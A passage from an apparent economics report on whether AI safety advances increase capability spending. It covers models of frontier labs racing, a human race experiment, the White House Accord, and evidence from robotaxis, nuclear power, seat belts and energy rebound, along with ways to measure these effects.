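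Gan also imposes a larger safety share on all three labs. Raising it from 5 to 25 per cent only cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs put all their remaining compute into capability research and stop serving customers. Interpolating between the results in the table suggests the chance would have fallen to about 46 per cent if research had stayed at half of compute. Most of the remaining danger comes from the speed the labs had already chosen. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance is 4.1 per cent.

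### How rivals answer one lab's restraint

Gan's results also give a rough estimate of the multiplier. One lab commits to a low research share, and the other two, which each start at 50 per cent, choose their best replies.

| Restrained lab's research share | Its own cut, in percentage points | Combined cut by the two rivals | Total cut per point of its own | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
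| 10% | 40 | 8 | 1.2 | 68% |
| 5% | 45 | 12 | 1.3 | 65% |
| 0.06% | 50 | 30 | 1.6 | 57% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals do too, but by less. They don't react at all to very small changes, which gives a multiplier of 1. Let Π be the prize, B what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, and N the number of labs. When the labs start nearly level, rivals slow down with the restrained lab if Π/B is above N(N − 2), and speed up if it is below. With three labs the cutoff is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan uses, so the lack of reaction to very small changes is partly a coincidence. With four labs the cutoff is 8, so the same ratio would lead rivals to speed up. The sign of ρ can therefore change when a new competitor enters the market.

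When there are more labs, each one also demands a larger hazard reduction in return for a month's delay, 5.0 per cent with two labs and 10.6 per cent with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but whether it raises the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

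Gan's most unusual suggestion is that complete openness would end the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace it would keep under the common rule. No developer does anything close to this now. Open releases come late and leave out a good deal, and foreign competitors can use them too.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

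On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it, the one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal monitoring of what its models can do and how well they are aligned
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
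3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no limit on research, so each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could make the labs do more safety work, but the example of the 25 per cent safety share shows that this achieves little while the race goes on. A voluntary promise to go slower would also fail, since each lab would do better by breaking it.

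In Gan's model, only the research share affects speed, so this conclusion follows almost directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor who could assure each company that its rivals had no secret lead would make pacing easier to sustain. The accord brings in outside auditors and commits the companies to regular meetings, but it doesn't require them to publish or exchange audit results. Without that requirement, it is hard to see how the accord could change what the companies expect of one another.

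### Competing for chips

Rivals also affect each other by buying the same chips. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each lab decides how much compute to buy at a given price. Safety follows the formula from the discussion of using up a breakthrough, s = T·X_s^α·p^(−θ), and performance p again grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. (This α and β are unrelated to profits.) A lab avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and its chance of winning is its share of total performance.

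The state of safety technology, T, enters only through s. Better technology lowers w, the chance that a given lab causes a disaster, and this makes performance more worth paying for. Jensen and colleagues did not report how much more compute the labs would buy, but their equations give an answer for two identical labs. If a disaster costs a lab only the prize it might have won, then each lab's best spending on performance compute, as a fraction of the prize, is

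β(1 − w)²(1/4 − θw/2)

With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, a lab would spend 12.5 per cent of the prize if there were no danger, and about 10 per cent if each lab had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A 1 per cent improvement in T raises performance compute by about 0.13 per cent when each lab's chance of causing a disaster is 5 per cent, and by about 0.03 per cent when it is 1 per cent. In both cases the labs also cut their own safety compute by roughly 0.6 per cent, an example of crowding out. Rivalry adds little to these effects, because evenly matched labs hardly react to each other in this kind of contest.

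The price of compute barely affects the result. If the price doubles, each lab spends about the same amount of money and gets about half as many chips. This matters when chips are scarce, because a developer that buys more after a safety success drives up the price, and its rivals may then do less capability research while spending as much as before. K would then rise more than the amount of research it pays for.

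Whether dearer compute makes AI safer depends on how hard it is to keep a more capable system safe. If a lab doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, safety falls by 29 per cent when θ is 2 and rises by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety if, and only if,

θ > α/β

This result rests on computer tests over many sets of values, not on a proof. Nobody has measured θ well for frontier AI, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

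### An experiment with human players

In models, equations determine how rivals react. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people react in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and the players split it if they tied.

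Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the game. The risk was highest for those who chose Unsafe every time, at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players who chose Unsafe half the time ran half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. This is weak evidence against strong risk compensation, since players did not choose Safe less often when the maximum risk was a third lower.

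The opponent's previous move mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time. If the opponent's move caused that increase, ρ would be about 0.15 from one round to the next, and the multiplier would be about 1.2.

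Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, while those ahead took fewer risks. The simple contest model predicts the reverse, that a firm tries less hard as it falls further behind its rival. People may dislike losing more than the model assumes, or the game may have made catching up look easy, since one Unsafe move could make up half a step.

The findings about opponents and falling behind came from analyses chosen after the original predictions had failed, and the researchers warn against treating these links as causal. For example, a player whose opponent cheats may have provoked the cheating several rounds earlier. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe at a real developer could harm its rivals and everyone else. People playing for small sums online are also a poor substitute for a company board with billions of dollars at stake. Still,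 the experiment supports a positive ρ, though it provides no evidence that ρ is close to 1.

### Who pays for the race?

None of these models explains how much money developers raise from investors. Fudenberg and Koh's firms develop at no cost, up to a fixed top speed. In Gan's model, labs own compute that doubles every six months whatever they do. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Jensen and colleagues let labs buy as much compute as they like, but the prize is fixed and the labs don't have to raise the money from anyone.

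The labs in Gan's model can still raise K by moving compute from customers to research, but only by as much as the compute they were giving customers. Any larger increase needs new money.

Investors could make ρ larger or smaller than it is in any of these models. After a safety success at Anthropic, they might put more money into OpenAI and Google as well, or they might move money from one developer to another. Suppose Anthropic raises $10 billion after such a success, and $4 billion of it would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. OpenAI may want to match Anthropic's larger training run, but it has $4 billion less to spend. If both companies spend everything they raise on capability, K rises by $6 billion.

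## What happened in other industries when safety improved or failed?

Money moved between rivals after a safety failure in the self-driving car business. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, fourteen months after a serious accident. Cruise's competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since raised more in one funding round than the roughly $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Nuclear power, road safety and energy efficiency offer older evidence. Some of it is better because researchers could count reactors, deaths and kilowatt-hours.

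### Cruise after the accident

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and dragged her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit on 24 October (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors has sliced Cruise's budget by $1B*). In January 2024 General Motors said it would halve its spending on Cruise that year, a cut of about $1 billion (Fox Business, *GM to cut spending on robotaxi unit Cruise in half*). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis and expected to save $1 billion a year (Fortune, 2024).

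General Motors' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2024, lets us check whether spending really fell. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's adjusted loss | 1.89 | 2.70 | 1.70 |
| Cash that Cruise used in its operations | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Money that General Motors put into Cruise | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Cruise's adjusted loss fell by 37 per cent in 2024, which General Motors attributes to the restructuring that began after the accident. But Cruise used 16 per cent more cash than in 2023. The two measures can differ because adjusted losses leave out special charges and because companies often record a cost before they pay it. Anyone who looked only at the cash would conclude that spending rose after the accident.

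The accident may also have ended a business that was failing anyway. Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to KQED. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market as reasons for its exit.

The case involved dishonesty as well as a safety failure, since Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the accident to a federal agency. The three fines that followed totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the planned $1 billion cut. Losing the permit cost Cruise much more than the fines, and an honest company might have regained it sooner.

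### Waymo's record and Waymo's money

Waymo is a natural comparison because it ran the same kind of service in the same city under the same regulator. The best independent study of its safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Robotaxi companies have to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers first picked out the Waymo incidents that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They then compared crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

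The gap varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The data end in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

If the Cruise accident frightened investors away from robotaxis in general, the effect didn't last. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* puts Waymo's value at $45 billion in October 2024, a year after the accident, and at $126 billion in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion. *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (Browning, 2026) reports that the company borrowed another $5 billion in October 2026.

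Comparing changes in the two companies' fortunes, as the studies of Europe's data protection law did with regions, can't separate the effect of safety from everything else that differed, because there is only one company on each side. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, had a very rich parent and lost a major competitor when Cruise closed. The IIHS study came out in July 2026, five months after the big funding round, so those investors can't have relied on it, though Waymo had published favourable figures of its own. Much of the new money also pays for opening in more cities. The equivalent in AI would be spending on serving customers, which K excludes.

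The number of accidents can rise while the accident rate falls if use grows fast enough. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. This is mostly good news for robotaxis, because many of their trips replace trips by more dangerous human drivers, but a more capable AI model doesn't usually replace something more dangerous.

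### The freeway ban

Waymo has since had its own safety failure. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to fix the problem. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

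The ban is a release condition in the sense used for AI models. It lasts until Waymo can show that it has corrected the fault, while the rest of the business continues, so better safety work would directly restore the lost service. A year earlier, the same regulator had rewarded Waymo with a much larger permitted area (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

It is too soon to see any effect on spending. Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026) reported on 4 December that Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares that would value the company at about $140 billion. That is higher than its valuation in February, but the talks are at an early stage, and there is no price from just before the ban to compare it with.

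### Nuclear orders were falling before Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, still defend the usual view that the accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet, and they argue that it also stifled innovation in nuclear physics.

The US nuclear industry was already shrinking before the 1979 accident. In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects because money was short and they expected to sell less electricity, according to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. No company started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013,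 according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. The accident can't have caused a halt that began two years earlier, although it may well have prolonged it.

One Virginia utility cancelled reactors both before and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 it gave up two at Surry, citing weak demand, labour problems, environmental opposition and tighter safety controls, according to Power Magazine. In 1980, in the wake of the accident, it abandoned a reactor at North Anna that was 4 per cent complete, and in 1982 it scrapped another there because of rising construction costs. If we counted only cancellations after 1979, both of those at North Anna would look like results of the accident.

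The early boom had also rested on a mistake about costs. According to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices from 1963 and lost heavily on 14 of them. Those low prices led many utilities to underestimate what later plants would cost. AI spending could similarly fall for financial reasons just after a safety incident, and people would probably blame the incident.

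### What the accident did to construction costs

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes the broadest study of costs, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. The study uses overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant excluding interest. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* attributes much of these increases to new safety requirements that the government applied to half-built plants.

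*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay, and accuses the study of selecting its data. The omission is serious for an investor. At 10 per cent interest, with money spent evenly during construction, interest adds about 28 per cent to the cost of a five-year project and about 77 per cent to the cost of an eleven-year one. If the longer project has 2.8 times the overnight cost of the shorter one, it costs nearly 4 times as much once interest is included.

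A worse problem for isolating the accident's effect is that slow plants were more likely to be unfinished when it happened. Suppose two plants started in 1970, and one took six years while the other would have taken fourteen with or without the accident. Only the slow one was still under construction in 1979, so it counts as affected by the accident. Costs were also already rising steeply. The Cato Institute reports that they rose 190 per cent across the 48 reactors that utilities began after 1967 and finished before the accident.

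The required modifications themselves were fairly cheap. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982), a symposium paper, put their cost at around $50 million per plant. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is $50 per kilowatt, or about $110 in 2010 dollars. By comparison, the most expensive American plants cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, according to data shown by AEI, a think tank. If the accident did raise costs greatly, it must have done so mainly through delay and redesign.

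AI developers are less exposed to this kind of cost. A reactor takes many years to build, and a new rule introduced partway through can force the builder to tear out finished work. A training run takes months, and a developer that has to stop one can usually use the chips for something else.

### Do drivers offset safer cars?

The economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) started the argument about risk compensation on the roads. The US government had begun to require seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that gave way in a crash in the late 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without these devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict the rates from 1966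 to 1972. Actual death rates were no lower than predicted.

Peltzman concluded that drivers had used up the whole benefit by driving less carefully. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died. The offset is

1 − (actual reduction in deaths) / (reduction expected with no change in behaviour)

so on his figures it was about 100 per cent.

The main objection to the prediction is that if the model omitted anything that made roads more dangerous after 1965, the effect would look exactly like careless driving. Robert Crandall and John Graham revisited the question in 1984 with a longer run of data. They found that the rules had saved many lives overall, with some sign of extra danger to people outside the cars.

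Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used a better design in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). American states passed their seat belt laws at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in belt use and deaths across states. They also looked separately at deaths among people whom a driver's belt doesn't protect, such as pedestrians and cyclists. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this, though belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

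Studies of other devices gave Peltzman more support. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State. A Munich taxi company had earlier fitted antilock brakes to only some of its cars. Those taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers took bends more sharply, according to observers who didn't know which cars had the brakes.

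Estimates of the offset therefore range from almost none of the safety gain to all of it, and much of the difference seems to depend on the type of device. Drivers can feel better brakes on every trip and learn to brake later, whereas they notice no effect from a seat belt until they crash. If AI developers behave the same way, a monitoring tool that staff use every day, and that lets them give agents more freedom, should produce more offsetting than better protection for stored model weights. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

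### The rebound effect as a method

Energy economists have the clearest way of measuring how much a behavioural response offsets an improvement. When a car goes further on each litre of fuel, driving gets cheaper and people drive more, so they save less fuel than engineers predicted, which is called the rebound effect. If driving rises by z per cent when efficiency improves by 1 per cent, fuel consumption falls by about 1 − z per cent, so z is the share of the expected saving that the extra driving cancels.

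If z is 0.2 and cars become 10 per cent more efficient, people drive about 1.9 per cent further. Fuel consumption then falls by 7.3 per cent instead of 9.1 per cent, so the extra driving uses up about a fifth of the saving.

Lucas Davis measured the effect in a field trial with clothes washers, published in 2008. Households in a small Kansas town received efficient machines for free, and then did 5.6 per cent more washing. With that increase, a machine that uses half as much energy per load would cut energy use by about 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if washing had stayed the same. The trial is good evidence because the households were given the machines, whereas people who buy an efficient washer may do so because they have a lot of washing. But we can't conclude much about energy use in general from one small town and one appliance.

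For cars, Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated in 2007 that Americans lost 4.5 per cent of the fuel saving to extra driving in the short run and about 22 per cent in the long run, with smaller losses as incomes rose. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, in *The Rebound Effect Is Overplayed* (2013), put the direct loss from greater use at 5 to 30 per cent across many uses of energy. Estimates for whole economies are much higher, because people spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded that these wider effects may remove more than half of the expected savings. In 2022, Anne Berner and colleagues found losses of roughly 80 to 100 per cent after two years in the United States and several European countries.

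The main objection to the low figures is that they measure only effects within the household. The high figures depend on economic models, or on statistical methods that attribute changes in energy use to efficiency, and both are prone to error. An estimate of ε from a single AI developer could be wrong in the same way as a household figure, because it would miss how rivals and investors respond.

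The method needs one change for AI. A 10 per cent gain in fuel efficiency cuts the fuel needed for each mile by a known amount, but nobody knows how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Let u be the percentage fall in danger from 1 per cent more safety output, with capability spending unchanged. Let v be the percentage rise in danger from 1 per cent more capability spending. The share of the safety gain lost to extra spending is then

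ε × v / u

In the small model of risk compensation, u and v were both 1, so the share of the gain lost was ε, or 1 per cent if ε is 0.01. But if doubling safety output removes only a tenth of the danger, u is about 0.15 and the same ε gives a loss of nearly 7 per cent. If u is 0.01 and v is still 1, the extra spending cancels the whole gain. So a very small elasticity can do serious harm if the safety research achieves little, and a much larger one may be acceptable if the research works well.

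### Why failures are easier to study than improvements

Researchers can compare spending before and after an accident, but a safety improvement seldom has a clear date that separates before from after. Waymo's cars entered the construction zone on 5 November, and the DMV banned them from freeways six days later. Waymo built up its good record on city streets over 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Investors learned of that record gradually, while the company was also adding cars and cities.

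Accidents are also large changes, and an elasticity describes a small one. Take the 37 per cent fall in Cruise's adjusted loss and suppose that the accident caused all of it. If the accident halved how safe people thought Cruise was, the elasticity of spending with respect to perceived safety is

ln(0.63) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.67

If it cut perceived safety by 90 per cent, the elasticity is only 0.2. Nobody measured perceived safety on a scale that would show the size of the drop, so the elasticity is uncertain. Even a correct figure might not apply to a 1 per cent improvement in safety, because a regulator either grants a permit or withdraws it, and a slightly better safety record may not change that decision.

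The size of the reaction doesn't follow the size of the harm. Nobody was injured at Three Mile Island, according to the World Nuclear Association, and Waymo's November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Both mattered because people took them as evidence about future accidents. A safety test that reveals a fault could have a similar effect on AI spending without any accident.

Evidence on failures is more useful for estimating what safety research is worth as a form of insurance. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an AI accident that would cut capability spending by 20 per cent, and that 1 per cent more safety output lowers that chance by a hundredth of itself. Expected capability spending then rises by

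0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or a hundredth of one per cent, which gives an ε of 0.01. These inputs are invented. If an accident only moved money from one developer to another, as it may have done with Cruise and Waymo, the loss to K could be close to zero and so would this part of ε.

### When the victims are not customers

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The regulator stopped the service, though Cruise's passengers could have happily kept riding. In Peltzman's account, pedestrians were also harmed, in that case by protection that benefited only drivers.

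Catastrophic AI risk falls largely on people who neither buy nor sell AI. A company that uses a model to write software bears almost none of the danger of someone else using it to build a weapon, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help build one. A robotaxi passenger has a strong reason to care how the car drives, because a crash could injure them. Evidence from products that mostly endanger their own users will therefore overstate how much reducing catastrophic risk raises AI sales.

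The same gap weakens risk compensation. Drivers risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to slow down when a car feels unsafe and some reason to speed up when it feels safer. An AI developer that ignores other people's losses reacts less to changes in safety, like the developer in the small model that underestimated the danger. Regulators and courts can make it take more of those losses into account, but a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay.

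## Which parameters can be measured, and what range do they give?

Capability spending, K, is a single worldwide total each year, so researchers can't study it the way they studied seat belt laws, by comparing American states that passed them in different years.

### Why yearly totals can't show the effect

Suppose ε is 0.01, so that 10 per cent more safety output raises K by 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that yearly growth in K varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Averaging over n independent years shrinks this noise to 15/√n points, which is the standard error. By the usual convention, an estimate counts as a real effect if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that test, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The number of years needed is therefore

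n = (2.8 × 15 / 0.1)² ≈ 176,000

Even this figure holds only if we know how fast K would have grown without the extra safety work. If half of the years have to serve as a comparison, it rises to about 706,000 years. A bigger change in safety output would be easier to detect, but doubling it raises K by only about 0.7 per cent, which would still take 3,600 years to detect. With ten years of data, the smallest change in K we could detect is about 13 per cent, so a doubling of safety output would show up only if ε were about 0.18 or more.

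Monthly figures add little information because developers sign contracts years ahead, so twelve months of spending are not twelve independent observations. Comparing developers with one another gives more data, but it measures differences in their spending rather than the change in total spending, K. If a safety result leads Anthropic to spend $100 million more and OpenAI responds by spending $50 million more, the difference between them is $50 million, while K has risen by $150 million.

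More data would not remove the bias that arises when capability spending drives safety spending. If every developer always gave safety 6 per cent of its research compute, the share Anthropic gave in one sample week, in-house safety spending would rise in exact proportion to research compute. The totals would then suggest an elasticity of 1 whatever the true value of ε. To avoid this bias, an economist would look for a change in safety funding that was unrelated to progress in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's grants don't qualify, because the foundation is richer when OpenAI is worth more. A cut in funding by a donor who had lost a fortune in shipping would be nearly ideal, but one donor's money is tiny compared with K.

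Advertisers have a similar problem even though they can run experiments. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical experiment could only narrow the return on the advertising to a range more than 100 percentage points wide, because sales to individuals vary so much that they obscure an advertisement's effect. The whole elasticity of capability spending therefore can't be measured, but some of its parts are much easier to study.

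### What share prices can show

An event study measures how much a piece of news changes the value of a company. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual steps. The analyst first estimates how the company's shares normally move with the market and with its industry, then uses those estimates to predict the return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return.

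The method is inaccurate when the news also moves rivals' shares. In July 2020 Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips, and its shares fell while those of its rival AMD rose. An industry index that includes AMD then makes Intel's loss look worse than it was. With good news, the method can instead understate the effect. Suppose a safety breakthrough raises one developer's shares by 10 per cent and its rivals' by 6 per cent, and these shares normally move together one for one. The abnormal return is only 4 per cent, because the method subtracts the industry-wide gain, which matters more for K. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected rivals out of the index or using price movements within the day.

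Anthropic's shares rose about 16 per cent on the day it announced its training delay, but we can learn very little from that about the announcement's effect. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, and there were only about six earlier days of trading from which to estimate normal price movements. The shares had closed their first day 13 per cent below the opening price and fell another 6 per cent before trading opened the next morning, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*. On 24 November they briefly traded below the offer price, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that they slipped again the day after the announcement. If ordinary daily moves have a standard deviation of 6 per cent, a single announcement has to move the price by about 17 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of being distinguishable from them.

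A developer's share price also reflects expected profit, which can rise when the company spends less. The share prices of companies that sell chips to every developer give a better idea of expected K. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development, Nvidia fell 3 per cent, AMD 4 per cent and Intel 6 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 per cent, but probably largely because OpenAI's chief executive had just said that the company would not go public this year. The news about slower development was a proposal, which is very different from a new result in safety research.

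Even a perfect study of chip makers could detect only large effects. If Nvidia's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 per cent a day, detecting an average effect of 1 per cent takes about 31 announcements. If ε is 0.01, a result that raised safety output by 1 per cent would raise K by 0.01 per cent. If Nvidia's value rose by the same 0.01 per cent, detecting the effect would take more than 300,000 such results.

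Studies of AI failures at companies other than frontier developers have found larger effects. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value, with small companies losing more. A study of five American banks and financial firms, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), reports an average abnormal loss of 21 per cent. With only five firms, one firm losing all its value would produce an average loss of 20 per cent even if the other four had not moved.

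*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares follow growth in AI use. Over the five days around a frontier model release, shares in the most exposed companies did 1.7 per cent better than those in the least exposed. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant. Major launches are about the biggest news the industry produces, so a typical safety finding would probably have no detectable effect on share prices.

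Combining different kinds of events can also hide real effects. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied American government bonds around 47 model releases. Long-term interest rates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. A study that combined new safeguards with newly discovered dangers could miss real effects in the same way.

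There is better evidence on rules than on safety itself. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by type of AI risk and tested whether investors earn more on shares that move with each type of news. Only misinformation news had a reliable effect. Its peaks mostly coincided with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear the rules are. The companies most exposed to misinformation news also invest more, which fits the idea that clear rules encourage spending. Shen could not test news about AI system safety because the articles did not yield a usable measure of it.

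An IMF study, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, found that companies with a larger EU presence and faster AI hiring had higher returns than others in the days around the EU's proposal of its AI Act in April 2021. This is some evidence that investors didn't expect the law mainly to add costs. However, the study compares companies with one another, so the same pattern could appear if the law hurt all of them but hurt these companies less.

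### Trials with customers

The effect of reliability on revenue is the easiest to measure, because a developer has many customers and can run trials that treat them differently. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran a small trial of this kind with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, with the number chosen at random. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

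The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The success rate people saw therefore fell from 90 to 50 per cent while bids fell by 22 per cent, and the elasticity is

ln(0.21/0.27) / ln(0.50/0.90) ≈ 0.43

Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45 cents and 25 cents, for an elasticity of 1. The participants reacted less than half as strongly, perhaps because they doubted their own ability to write a good prompt. If their elasticity of 0.43 also held for office software, raising a model's success rate from 99 to 99.5 per cent would raise what people pay by about 0.2 per cent. But the mistakes here were harmless errors in drawing diagrams, and a business that fears a lawsuit could react much more strongly to a rare error.

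Buyers can respond to safety only if they notice it. In another experiment, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), people chose whether to hand tasks to AI systems of uncertain quality. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure of quality helped them avoid the bad systems, but even with full disclosure they delegated less than they should have. A good trial would therefore separately vary whether business customers get a safer model and whether they are told about its safety. Comparing the four groups would show how much of any extra revenue came from the safety itself and how much from buyers knowing about it.

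The trial would also have to separate customers by type. *State of AI* found that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices while hobbyists switch to cheap models, so an average across both groups might not describe either.

The number of customers an experiment needs depends on how much their spending varies. In the advertising experiments, the standard deviation was commonly ten times the average. Detecting a 2 per cent rise in revenue between two equal groups would then take 4 × (2.8 × 10 / 0.02)², or about 7.8 million customers. That is in line with the more than 10 million person-weeks that Lewis and Rao say an informative experiment can require. If the developer can predict business customers' spending well enough to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the average, it needs about 78,000 customers to detect a 2 per cent rise and about 3,100 to detect a 10 per cent rise.

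Developers can get similar evidence by staggering the release of a safeguard they already plan to introduce. They could switch on a new misuse filter for some accounts in March and for the others in June, then compare the two groups in April and May. The order has to be random, because a developer that protected its riskiest accounts first would be comparing very different customers.

Because only the whole industry's revenue matters here, the analyst also needs to know what customers buy elsewhere when they leave a provider. OpenRouter's private records make this possible, since Borri and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the marketplace's users buy from at least two providers. Its public figures are less useful, because *Demand for LLMs* (2025) has data on an app's use of a model only while the app was among the top 20.

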